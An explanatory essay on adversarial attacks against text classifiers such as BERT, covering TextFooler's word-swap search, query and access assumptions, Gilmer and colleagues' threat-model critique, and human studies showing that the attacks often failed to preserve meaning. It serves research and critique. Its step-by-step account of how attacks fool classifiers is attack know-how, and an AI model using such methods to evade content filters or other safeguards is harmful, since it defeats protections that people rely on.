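# Why adversarial NLP research before 2022 lacked a compelling threat model

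## Text attacks and threat models: the background

Adversarial natural language processing (adversarial NLP) is the study of text designed to make language software fail. Between about 2017 and 2022, most of this work concerned text classifiers. Researchers swapped words or altered letters until a classifier gave a wrong answer, and they often presented the result as a security problem. Critics replied that researchers seldom said who would mount such an attack or what the attacker would gain.

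A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. A spam filter labels mail as spam or legitimate, and a sentiment classifier labels a review as positive or negative. An entailment classifier takes two sentences and labels the second as following from the first, contradicting it, or neither. A classifier learns its rules from thousands of labeled texts instead of having them written by hand. For a new text, it computes a score for each label, usually a probability, and outputs the label with the highest score.

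### Adversarial examples, from images to text

OpenAI's blog post *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) defines an adversarial example as an input that someone has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the post and had coined the term some years before, defended this definition in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018). The input need not be a small alteration of a clean one, or an alteration of anything. Goodfellow counts his own phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material", because he had deliberately looked for a setting that would fool the model. The attempt does not have to succeed either. If only successes counted, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition.

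"Perturbation" is a narrower term than "adversarial example". It means a change to an existing input, such as a swapped word or an inserted character, but many papers use the two terms interchangeably. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as the product of a worst-case perturbation. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a page in the TextAttack documentation, distinguishes them. TextAttack, a library of attacks, searches only for perturbations, while adversarial examples also include inputs that someone writes from scratch.

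The narrow usage comes from research on images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a neural network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. Write x for the image, as a list of m pixel values between 0 and 1, f for the classifier and l for the wrong label. They then sought the change r that solves this problem:

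minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here ‖r‖₂ is the size of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel differences. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it, and the changes they found were still too small for a person to see. The network labelled one set of altered pictures, all of different things, as "ostrich". The changes needed to be small so that each picture still clearly showed the same object, which meant the original label was still right and the network was wrong. The finding was interesting because of its bearing on how neural networks generalise.

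Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied the method to text. The use they had in mind was the analysis of communications in terrorist networks, but their experiment attacked a sentiment classifier for film reviews, "in lieu of intelligence reports". A pixel can take almost any value, but a replacement word has to come from the dictionary, so they computed the direction of change that would hurt the model most and chose the dictionary word closest to it. Changing about 9 words per review, in reviews that averaged 71 words, made the model misclassify all 2,000 of its training reviews. For example, "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" became "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night". Any reader would notice the change, and Papernot and colleagues left grammar and indistinguishability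 to future work. Zhang and colleagues credit a later paper by Jia and Liang as the first, and date the topic from 2017, when many NLP researchers began working on it.

### The standard attack

By 2019 the usual text attack had settled into a form that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, wrote down in one line. Start from a text x that the classifier F labels correctly, and search for a text x′ such that

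F(x′) ≠ F(x) and Sim(x′, x) ≥ ε

Sim scores the similarity of two texts from 0 to 1, usually based on meaning and grammar, and ε is a threshold set by the researcher. The first condition requires the label to change. The second keeps x′ close to x, which serves the same purpose as limiting pixel distance in image attacks.

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) divides sixteen published attacks, including HotFlip, DeepWordBug and BERT-Attack, into the same four components. A goal function defines success. Constraints, such as a similarity threshold, rule out unacceptable changes. A transformation generates possible changes, and a search method selects which of them to try. New attacks often reused most components of earlier ones and replaced one or two.

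The attack skips texts that the model already misclassifies. The attack success rate is the share of attempted inputs for which the attack changes the model's prediction. In one run that TextAttack documents, the model misclassified 43 of 200 film reviews before the attack. The attack changed the prediction for 128 of the other 157, a success rate of 81.5%.

Morris and colleagues give a short example, the review "Perfect performance by the actor". Their classifier, which uses Google's language model BERT, rates the review positive with 99% confidence. TextFooler, an attack by Jin and colleagues, first submits the whole review, then resubmits it with each word left out in turn and records how far the score for "positive" falls. If the score falls furthest without "perfect", the program collects up to 50 near-synonyms of that word and discards those that are the wrong part of speech or change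 the sentence's meaning too much. It then submits the review with each remaining candidate in place. The classifier rates "Spotless performance by the actor" negative with 100% confidence, so the search ends. If no candidate had flipped the label, the program would have kept the one that lowered the score most and gone on to the next word.

Each text submitted to the model is a query. This search needs at most 56 queries: one for the original, five for the deletions and up to 50 for the candidates. Longer reviews usually need more. Against BERT, Jin and colleagues used an average of 166 queries for reviews of about 20 words and 1,134 for reviews of about 215. Other attacks need fewer. The run on 200 reviews, which used DeepWordBug against an older kind of network, averaged 32.7.

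The information each query returns matters more than the number of queries. TextFooler requires a confidence score every time. If the classifier returned only the label "positive", the five deletions might well all produce the same output, and the program would have no basis for choosing which word to replace.

### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes in the input. Papernot and colleagues assumed this access, while Jin and colleagues assumed only that the attacker can see the model's label and confidence. An attacker with decision-only access sees only the system's verdict, pass or block. OpenAI uses a picture of an airplane to illustrate the difference between seeing confidence scores and seeing only a decision. If the output is "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat", a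 tiny change to the picture shifts the percentages, so the attacker can see which changes help, but if the output is just "airplane", the same change usually reveals nothing. Researchers often call both score access and decision-only access "black box", and Goodfellow asks them to specify which they mean.

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), a paper on image classifiers, observes that neither gradients nor confidence scores are available in most real-world scenarios. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) calls decision-only attacks the most compelling threat to deployed systems. Hiding the scores does not remove the model's errors. An attacker can still train a substitute model, find adversarial examples for it, and try them on the real target, where they often work too.

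### The questions a threat model must answer

Access is one part of a threat model, which states who attacks a system, what they want, what they know and what they can do. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) has the field's fullest list of such questions. Gilmer and colleagues could find no convincing case of an attacker who needs imperceptible changes, meaning ones a person does not notice.

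A threat model first specifies the attacker's goal, including whether any error will do or only a particular one. In an example from Goodfellow, an intruder at a face-recognition gate must be mistaken for someone with access, not just for anybody else. A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows about the system and the action space, which is the set of inputs the attacker may submit. The starting point matters too, because some attackers must alter a text they did not choose, while others can pick one or write their own. Finally, a threat model specifies who moves first and whether the contest repeats. A defender who sees the attacks first can train on them and, in Goodfellow's judgment, usually wins. Defending a finished model against an attacker who can study it and adapt is much harder.

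The table answers these questions for an email spammer and for the film review attack of Jin and colleagues.

| Question | Email spammer | Film review attack |
|---|---|---|
| What is the goal? | To get an advertisement into people's inboxes | To change the label; no stated gain from doing so |
| What does the attacker know? | Often only whether a message got through, and sometimes not even that | The label and confidence score for every text submitted |
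| Which inputs may they submit? | Any message that still delivers the advertisement | Rewordings that stay above a similarity threshold |
| What is the starting point? | None, or an advertisement of the spammer's own | A review from a test set that the model classifies correctly |
| Who moves first? | Spammer and filter keep responding to each other | The defender, who fixes the model before the attack begins |

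Spammers were at work decades before anyone perturbed images or film reviews, and the answers in their column are based on what they do. They may write a message from scratch or put the advertisement in a picture. Gilmer and colleagues repeat an older distinction between a spammer who would be happy to get any content through and one who has a particular message to deliver. Only the second has a starting point in any useful sense, which the spammer chose.

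It is harder to say what the spammer knows. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) mentions that spammers can get feedback from non-delivery reports and mail-server errors, which operators would do well to withhold. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek studied spammers' practice of padding messages with words typical of legitimate email. They tested an active version, which relies on feedback from the filter, and a passive version, which needs none.

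Research on attacking film review classifiers is technically precise, but neither Jin and colleagues nor the survey by Zhang and colleagues identifies who would want a film review misclassified. Jin and colleagues include a section headed "Threat Model", but it describes the attacker in two sentences, both about access to the model. The survey's section on threat models covers knowledge, target, granularity (whether the attack alters characters, words or sentences) and motivation. The only motivations it lists are testing a model's robustness and improving it, which are a researcher's reasons.

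This gap affects the other rows as well. Without a goal, we can't tell whether a close paraphrase is the right limit on the attacker's inputs, or why the attacker should have to start from a review that the model classifies correctly. In the TextAttack run, the model misclassified 43 reviews before the attack started, so anyone who only wanted a misclassified review could have used one of those. The direction of the error matters too. Jin and colleagues also attacked a fake-news detector, and found it easy to make the detector label a real article as fake but much harder to make it label a fake one as real. Someone spreading fake news needs the second kind of error, and a success rate that combines both kinds doesn't show how often the attack produces it.

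### What "before 2022" means

The main critique of this research in NLP came from Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), who proposed in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that security work should start from the goals of real attackers. They posted the paper on 19 October 2022, six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, so their critique was not a response to it. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) warned that the model would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions" despite efforts to make it refuse inappropriate requests. By the time the paper appeared that December in the proceedings of EMNLP, a leading NLP conference, anyone could try to talk ChatGPT out of its refusals.

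"Pre-2022" therefore describes a style of research and is only approximate as a date. Doubts had already appeared within NLP by 2020, when *From Hero to Zéroe* called synonym and paraphrase attacks implausible for spamming or posting on social media. The style also continued after the critique. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) still treats imperceptibility as a necessary property of an attack. *Q-FAKER* (2025) attacks classifiers for disinformation, toxicity, spam and sensitive information, on datasets that Chen and colleagues had assembled, but it keeps the older practice of grading each adversarial text on fluency, grammar and similarity to the original.

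## The argument that no real attacker needs imperceptible changes

The most complete argument against research on imperceptible attacks is about images. In July 2018, Gilmer and colleagues reviewed papers that propose defences against small perturbations and claim that these improve security. Well over fifty of the papers used what the review calls the standard rules. Under these rules, the attacker receives an image drawn at random from the data, may change it by no more than a small distance ε, and wins if the classifier then makes a mistake.

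Gilmer and colleagues exempt older research on spam filters, malware detectors and network intrusion from their criticism. They mention one spam study that also limited how much the attacker could change, but for a realistic reason. They also don't object to studying small perturbations for reasons other than security, such as learning how neural networks generalise.

Set out as premises, which they do not number themselves, their argument runs as follows.

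1. Anyone who claims to improve security should assume an attacker who could plausibly exist, and should be able to name at least one system where the assumed rules hold.
2. The standard rules best fit an attacker who cannot choose the starting image and whose changes must escape all human notice.
3. No convincing example of such an attacker is known. Real attackers can make visible changes, choose another starting point or build an input from scratch.
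4. In the scenarios that researchers do cite, such as altered stop signs, the attacker has cheaper ways to get the same result.
5. An attacker who is content with any error can wait for the classifier's ordinary mistakes, and many defences against small perturbations make those mistakes more frequent.

They conclude that the case that defences against small perturbations improve security is weak. Researchers, they say, should either study more realistic attackers or give another reason for the work. The first premise requires only a rough sketch of a threat, which may be a future one.

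### Five action spaces

To support the claim about real attackers, Gilmer and colleagues sorted attacks by what the attacker may submit.

| Action space | Starting point | What the attacker must preserve | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given | Everything a person could detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Given | The content of that particular input | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match illegally |
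| Non-suspicious input | Attacker's choice | The appearance of a genuine input | Slipping a command to a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | Attacker's choice | Some payload, such as an advertisement | Sending spam |
| Unconstrained input | Attacker's choice | Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The voice assistant example depends on two assumptions. The attacker hides a command, say to unlock a door, in a voicemail or a television advertisement. The sound has to seem innocent only if someone is in the room and the device does not confirm the command aloud. Gilmer and colleagues admit that these assumptions may not hold. If either fails, the attacker can play any sound, and the case belongs in the last row.

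An attacker with fewer restrictions can do everything a more restricted one can, and more, so a defence against small changes may fail against larger ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on the best defence then available for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Others had failed to break that defence under the standard rules. When Gilmer and colleagues altered only background pixels, leaving every digit legible, the defended classifier had no resistance. They also drew a line at a random angle across each image, which takes no knowledge of the model, and needed a median of six attempts to cause an error.

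### Viewers who put up with visible changes

A pirate who streams a boxing match has to get past software that compares the stream with the copyrighted broadcast. Cropping the picture, adding a wide border or filming a television screen may be enough. Viewers can see the changes, but they want to watch the fight without paying. Gilmer and colleagues describe them as colluding with the attacker. Someone who posts compromising pictures to harass a person has a neutral audience, but only needs to keep the victim recognisable.

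Real attackers have used changes that anyone could see. *Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019) searched about four million images from two Chinese platforms, Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, and found more than 4,000 pornographic advertisements distorted to get past automatic filters. The advertisers blurred the pictures, added noise or removed the colour, which defeats filters that look for skin tones. Enough of the picture survived to attract customers.

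Of these images, 35.6% got past all four detectors that Yuan and colleagues tried, including Google's and Yahoo's. They counted only images that had already evaded at least one of the four, so this figure is not an attack success rate. The search also could not rule out subtler changes on these platforms. But it found thousands of working attacks whose makers did not need subtlety. At the time, according to Yuan and colleagues, no evidence of near-invisible attacks had surfaced outside research.

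### The knocked-over stop sign

Papers on small perturbations often mention a self-driving car that misreads a stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues ask what someone who wanted to cause a crash would do. Designing a subtle alteration takes expertise and considerable work, and the alteration may fail on the car's real software or in different light. The attacker could instead cover the sign with a bag or a picture of another sign, or knock it down, without knowing anything about machine learning. Signs also fall over in the wind, so the designers of self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs even if nobody attacks them.

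Other popular scenarios have a similar problem. A driver could alter a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but sending the ticket to the wrong person is likely to prompt human review. A clear spray that overexposes the photograph defeats the human reviewer too. A fraudster could alter a cheque so that the bank's software reads a larger amount, but a teller who looks at the image will see the real amount, whereas ordinary forgery fools both the software and the teller.

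Comparing the effort that attacks require is persuasive for these cases but weaker as a general premise, because that effort can change. Once somebody has packaged an attack as software, the next user needs much less skill. A fallen sign also affects one junction and is easy to spot and repair, whereas a digital attack may work on every copy of a program. Gilmer and colleagues grant that subtlety can strengthen an attack on a stop sign, but they argue that a defender should first consider what the attacker would do most readily.

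### The test set attack

In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits unmodified inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Every defence they surveyed made some errors on ordinary test inputs and was therefore open to this attack. They list eleven papers whose defences increased this test error.

People have carried out something like this attack for fun on Not Hotdog, a phone app that judged whether a photograph contained a hot dog. Users posted pictures of things that fooled it, including a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. Presumably few of these users knew anything about the model.

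Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, worked out how much damage the attack can do if the attacker may repeat a mistake after finding it. Let r be the error rate on ordinary inputs and m the number of submissions. The attacker needs 1/r tries on average to find a mistake and then sends it again and again, so the share of submissions that the classifier gets wrong is about

(m − 1/r) / m

With an error rate of 2% and 10,000 submissions, the attacker needs about 50 tries and then causes some 9,950 errors.

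Suppose a defence halves the damage from small perturbations but doubles the ordinary error rate. The first row below uses Goodfellow's error rate of 2%; the other error rates are invented for illustration.

| Classifier | Ordinary error | Error under small perturbations | Average tries to find a mistake | Errors in 10,000 submissions, with repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2% | 90% | 50 | about 9,950 |
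| Defended | 4% | 45% | 25 | about 9,975 |

The defended classifier is much safer when measured by the standard rules, but slightly worse against an attacker who submits unaltered inputs. That attacker gets past it in half the time.

This reversal depends on the attacker being free to choose which input to submit. The pirate has to stream tonight's match and cannot substitute another video that the filter misses. An attacker who must submit one particular input, and does so without changing it, succeeds 2% of the time against the undefended classifier and 4% against the defended one. Perturbing the input raises these rates to 90% and 45%. The defence is therefore a real obstacle for this attacker, provided the perturbations are small.

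Goodfellow gives two cases that differ in how easily an attacker can search for a system's mistakes. An intruder who tests disguises at a guarded gate risks arrest with each failure, so they have little chance to search unless they can buy the same recognition software and practise at home. Someone trying to get a faked political image past a detector can upload many candidates from anonymous accounts. Any damaging image will do, and one success can spread widely. The test set attack is therefore a serious objection to a defence for the image detector, but a much weaker one to a defence for the gate.

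### When would an attacker have to be subtle?

Gilmer and colleagues concede that an attacker often benefits from being hard to notice. The attack may last longer before anyone stops it, and the attacker can more easily deny having done anything.

These advantages explain why an attacker would prefer a subtle change if it took no more effort than an obvious one. They do not justify a hard limit, because a visible change that works for a week is still useful. Under the standard rules, a change slightly larger than ε does not count as an attack. A real attacker who failed with a subtle change would try a stronger one or a different starting point.

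A hard limit makes sense if the attacker has to work with a particular input and someone who could stop the attack inspects it in time. Several researchers have proposed such cases.

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, imagine an insurer that pays for skin surgery only if a classifier confirms the diagnosis from a photograph. A dishonest dermatologist can't safely send in another patient's picture, because skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints and the insurer could compare them with earlier ones. An expert might also review the picture. The dermatologist therefore adds faint noise, ideally to borderline cases on which experts disagree. In experiments on classifiers for eye disease, collapsed lungs and skin cancer, this kind of noise cut accuracy to zero when the attacker had full access to the model.

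The insurer's rule was hypothetical, however, and a conspicuous patch on the image also brought accuracy below 1%. The attacker therefore needs subtlety only to get past the human reviewer. That reviewer has never seen the original photograph, so the altered one can differ visibly from it as long as it looks like a normal picture of the patient's skin.

Advertising offers a more immediate motive. Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018), in *AdVersarial*, studied ad-blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance, and replied to Gilmer and colleagues that the usual threat model is "entirely appropriate" for this application. An ad network can download the blocker and study it at leisure. It also has to show specific advertisements, so it cannot keep trying new ones until one gets past the blocker. Tramèr and colleagues fooled all seven visual detectors they tested, with success rates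 of 100%.

The case for the fixed starting point is good, but the need for invisibility is less clear. Tramèr and colleagues want the user not to notice the attack, but the user is supposed to see the advertisement. A visible pattern would make the advertisement uglier and might annoy people, which an ad network has reason to avoid, but it would still reach its audience.

The best potential example of an attacker who needs imperceptible changes came much later, from research on elections. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has broken into the systems of a company that prints ballots. The attacker adds faint marks to an empty bubble so that a machine learning classifier reads it as filled. If the voter leaves that race blank, the attacker's candidate gains a vote. If the voter fills in a rival's bubble, the ballot appears to contain two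 votes in that race, and officials may discard the voter's choice.

Here the attacker must go unnoticed, because the voter holds the ballot before the machine counts it. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) explicitly require that a voter who looks at the ballot not suspect that someone has filled it in or tampered with it. Every blank bubble should look the same, so the voter knows what the original looked like without having seen it, and an altered bubble has to be nearly indistinguishable from a clean one to avoid suspicion.

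Printing and scanning weakened the attack considerably, but Mahmood and colleagues calculate that even a 5% success rate could change the result of some close races. Kamal and colleagues later printed and scanned 144,000 adversarial examples. Neither group attacked a classifier that election officials use, and hand audits of the paper ballots could still reveal a wrong result. The claim that no attacker needs indistinguishable changes is therefore too strong if it means that no such attacker is conceivable, but it has held up well as a description of known attacks. One plausible attack on ballots does little to justify dozens of general-purpose defences for photographs. Gilmer and colleagues had allowed that a realistic case might emerge, and they wanted researchers to study any such case closely.

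### Goodfellow's dissents

Goodfellow co-wrote the critique but recorded two disagreements in it. In one, his co-authors reason that a classifier whose mistakes fill a larger volume of possible inputs should be easier to attack. Goodfellow replies that volume usually doesn't matter, because an attacker cares whether mistakes are easy to find, work repeatedly and also fool other models. His example is the fast gradient sign method, a simple attack that computes one altered image from each original. These isolated points have no volume, but undefended models misclassify most of them.

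In his view, researchers should weigh the two error rates by how often they expect an attack. If attackers supply a share p of all inputs, the defence in the table above removes 45 percentage points of error on that share and adds 2 points on the rest. It breaks even when

45p = 2(1 − p)

which gives p ≈ 4.3%. For a real defence, tested on the ImageNet collection of photographs, Goodfellow put the break-even point at 7.1%. He warned that such figures flatter the defence, since a better attack could reduce its measured accuracy. They also assume that the attackers use small perturbations. If they use the test set attack, a defence that raises ordinary error never breaks even.

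By 2019 Goodfellow had moved further from his co-authors, who recommended reducing ordinary test error. He calculated that error would have to fall to roughly 1 in 10,000 to limit an attacker with 10,000 submissions to a 5% success rate, and he doubted that many tasks allow such accuracy. He proposed models that keep changing after deployment, so that an attacker who finds a mistake cannot exploit it forever. He was objecting to his co-authors' remedy, but his objection adds to their criticism of the standard rules, because most existing defences produce a fixed model.

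In his other dissent, a footnote, Goodfellow defends research on small perturbations as basic science. He says that work revealing how deep networks function or fail is useful and may later matter for security. In a lecture the same year, he explains that the size limit let researchers test classifiers on images outside their labelled collections without paying people to label every new image, which is slow and expensive. A new image can inherit the label of a labelled one if the two are close enough. Goodfellow calls it a misconception that the change should be small in order to be imperceptible. He would like it to be as large as possible, so long as the label remains correct.

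On this account, the standard rules are a laboratory exercise, which he called a "toy game". He had hoped that some simple method would solve the exercise and also work on harder problems. Instead, the best defences came from optimising directly for the test and failed against other kinds of changes, which he found disappointing. Work on small perturbations can still be defended as basic research, since a failed hope can teach something, but it now seems further from providing practical security. Theorists have continued to study these perturbations, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

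A 2019 Alignment Forum post, *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models*, argues that machine learning experts usually understand the distinction in its title, but that journalists and policy people often miss it. *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a classifier that labels an altered picture of a cat as guacamole. Nobody has any use for this, and the speaker says that it is "not a real threat", but it points to a fundamental weakness in machine learning models.

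The post may be too kind to the experts. Even if they knew that they were working on a puzzle, some described it as a practical security problem. Gilmer and colleagues quote one paper that calls small perturbations a "major security concern in real-world applications" and another that warns of "great security danger" to commercial systems.

### Which premises carry over to text

Any claim about security needs a plausible attacker, whatever the type of input. The arithmetic of the test set attack also applies to text. At the ordinary error rate in the TextAttack run on film reviews, someone who wanted any kind of error would need fewer than five tries on average. Results on images do not show whether defences for text classifiers also raise ordinary error.

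A person can reword a message by hand in a minute, with no equipment, so this is the obvious alternative to an automated search for synonyms. But attack libraries have made the automated search easy too, and only new evidence about what people do can show which method they prefer. For film reviews, there is no known gain from either method to weigh against the effort.

The claim that text attackers don't need subtle changes also requires evidence about real attackers and their readers. Yuan and colleagues offer a little. Some of the advertisers they studied disguised their contact details with slang, emoji or characters that sound alike, apparently to evade software that reads text in images. Customers still had to decipher them. Finlayson and colleagues offer evidence on the other side, describing medical providers who look for subtle combinations of diagnostic codes that bring in higher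 payments. These bills have to survive an auditor's reading, so the providers have a reason to be discreet. But the auditor has no earlier version to compare a bill with, so it only has to look plausible.

The similarity threshold of Jin and colleagues closely resembles the standard rules, but the justification for the limit is harder to transfer from images to text. A tiny change to the pixels of a photograph almost never changes what it shows, whereas replacing "perfect" with "terrible" changes a single word and reverses the verdict of a review. Counting changed words therefore does not guarantee that the old label still applies. The term "indistinguishable" is also a problem, because a reader who compares two versions of a sentence can see which word is different, while a change of one brightness level in a pixel can be invisible even with both pictures side by side. Morris and colleagues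 had to adapt the five action spaces when they applied them to text in a separate 2020 paper.

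## What imperceptible can mean in text, and whether the attacks achieved it

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) write in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different texts are "never entirely indistinguishable", and ask what an adversarial example in text could then be.

Many papers used "imperceptible" in a sense other than its ordinary one. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) distinguishes visual from semantic imperceptibility. Visual imperceptibility means that someone reading fast may miss the change, such as two swapped letters. Semantic imperceptibility means that the text keeps its meaning, even if the changed words are obvious. TextFooler and most other synonym attacks aim for semantic imperceptibility, the less literal sense.

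### Four constraints

Morris and colleagues adapted the five action spaces of Gilmer and colleagues into four constraints that an attacker may have to meet. For each constraint, they altered Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" in a way that violates that constraint.

| Constraint | What it requires | A line that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The text keeps its meaning | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
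| Grammaticality | The change adds no grammatical errors | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| Overlap | Most of the characters stay the same | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | The text does not look altered | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

The "gonna" line keeps the meaning, but a reader who knows Shakespeare would suspect it, since the word was first recorded in 1806. Non-suspicion depends on context. A sentence that passes in a small child's homework might look odd in an academic paper. Judging non-suspicion, unlike judging semantics or overlap, does not require comparing the text with the original, which most readers of an altered text never see.

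Few attackers need to meet all four constraints. A plagiarist trying to evade a plagiarism checker has to hand in grammatical prose, but someone distributing pirated PDFs can leave obvious traces, as can the pirate who streams a boxing match. The semantics constraint is mostly a proxy for keeping the correct label the same, and an edit can preserve the meaning while changing the label. If a classifier distinguishes Modern from Early Modern English, for example, replacing "why" with "wherefore" does this.

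### How two leading attacks fared with human judges

Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which breeds successive generations of reworded texts and keeps the most damaging ones. Both attacks were supposed to preserve meaning and grammar without arousing suspicion. The researchers sampled 100 successful attacks for each combination of attack and dataset. All the datasets were film or business reviews. Ten workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, compared each altered review with its original, with the differences highlighted. The workers rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning.

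Morris and colleagues set the bar at an average of 4, which corresponds to "agree". TextFooler scored 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70.

The wording of the question matters because earlier studies had often asked how "similar" the two texts were, and people tend to call two passages similar if they differ by only a few words, even when those words reverse the meaning. Some of the failures were obvious. One film review said the film's makers "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride", which TextFooler changed to "deliver a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier switched from positive to negative, which was arguably correct, since the altered review is no longer praise.

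The attacks also introduced grammatical errors. LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, found more errors after the attack than before in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as putting "a" or "an" before a plural, which rose from 20 instances to 294 across 3,115 texts.

In the non-suspicion test, judges read short film reviews one at a time, half of them altered by TextFooler, and guessed which ones a computer had changed. Their accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing. They flagged 57% of the altered reviews and 19% of the originals.

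### Success and the similarity threshold

The similarity threshold ε in the standard attack now looks like the number that matters most. Attack programs represent a word as a vector u, a list of numbers, and compare it with a possible replacement v by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way. TextFooler accepted any replacement with a cosine of at least 0.5, an angle of up to 60 degrees. When Morris and colleagues asked people which swaps preserve meaning, the answers supported a threshold of 0.9, or about 26 degrees. They rebuilt TextFooler with this limit, a threshold of 0.98 for whole passages, and a grammar check. They then ran both versions against BERT.

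| Dataset | Success with the original constraints | Success with the stricter constraints |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp, business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI, entailment | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI, entailment | 95.1% | 14.8% |

On the three review datasets, the average rating for meaning rose to about 4, and judges' accuracy at spotting altered reviews fell to 58.8%. The word threshold caused most of the drop in attack success. Without it, the success rate rose back to between 53% and 87%, whereas removing the grammar check added at most a point or two.

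Lax constraints therefore accounted for much of the reported success and some of the reported progress. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than had been reported for GeneticAttack, but GeneticAttack had worked under a stricter constraint, a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 between a word and its replacement. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same constraints, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often, with 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose constraints and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones. It also needed more than 40 times as many queries, so TextFooler's search was a real advance for an attacker who pays for each query.

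The strict figures may be too low. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, point out that people also accept some swaps that score well below 0.9, and the stricter attack throws these away. Their own verdict on the existing attacks is harsher still, though. They showed workers single swaps in context and asked, on a scale of 1 to 7, whether the meaning survived. For TextFooler, the best of four attacks, 24% of swaps scored above 5, "somewhat agree". Most attacks change several words. If q is the share of acceptable swaps and p(i) the share of attacks that change i words, the share of attacks in which every swap is acceptable is roughly

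Σ p(i) · qⁱ

With q at 24%, an attack that changes two words passes about 6% of the time, and one that changes three words passes about 1% of the time. Hauser and colleagues estimate that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve meaning. The formula assumes that swaps are independent. They are not, but Hauser and colleagues think the assumption favours the attacks.

Requiring every word swap to preserve meaning is a demanding standard, because a long review can lose the exact sense of several words and still be plainly favourable. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that people labelled its altered IMDB reviews with an accuracy only 2% lower than for the originals. To an attacker who cares only about a review's overall verdict, this figure would matter more than a rating of each swap.

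Label changes were still common enough to be a problem for people who wanted to use the attacks as tests. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) collected machine-generated examples for sentiment, entailment and related tasks. Automatic filters removed 60–80% of them. Human review then removed 30–40% of the rest because annotators could not agree on a label, and 20–30% because the correct label had changed.

The task itself may be the problem, since it requires changing a model's output by swapping a few words while keeping the meaning intact. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment in which people wrote such examples by hand and tried to respect these constraints. Their texts were no better than the algorithms', but they needed only a handful of queries, while the algorithms might need thousands. This supports the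 suspicion that a real attacker would just reword the message.

### When the similarity checker makes the mistake

People can't check every candidate text, so the standard attack usually uses a second model to score similarity. If this model misses a change in meaning, the classifier's new answer may be correct. Morris calls a text that fools the similarity model in this way a second-order adversarial example.

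In one case the premise was "Two bearded men sit side by side" and the second sentence was "Two men are sitting down". The entailment classifier correctly judged that the second follows from the first. An attack then changed the second sentence to "Two women are standing down", and the classifier switched to "contradiction", which is also correct. The Universal Sentence Encoder, which many attacks use to check that an edit preserves meaning, gave the two versions a similarity of 0.93, so a standard attack would have recorded a flaw in the classifier.

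Morris searched for such cases by replacing at least three words in a sentence with their antonyms while keeping the similarity score high. Ordinary adversarial examples, found by swapping in synonyms, turned up more than twice as often at any threshold. Morris takes this as a sign that most published examples reveal real errors in the classifier. The inference is loose because the two rates come from different attacks, and neither measures how many of TextFooler's successes depend on a mistake by the checker. Human ratings are better evidence on that point and are less reassuring.

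The checker is also less reliable on long texts, because changing one word moves the score less than it would in a short text. The same threshold therefore allows more damage in a long review. Jin and colleagues dealt with this by comparing only a window of 15 words around each swap.

### Readers who see only the altered text

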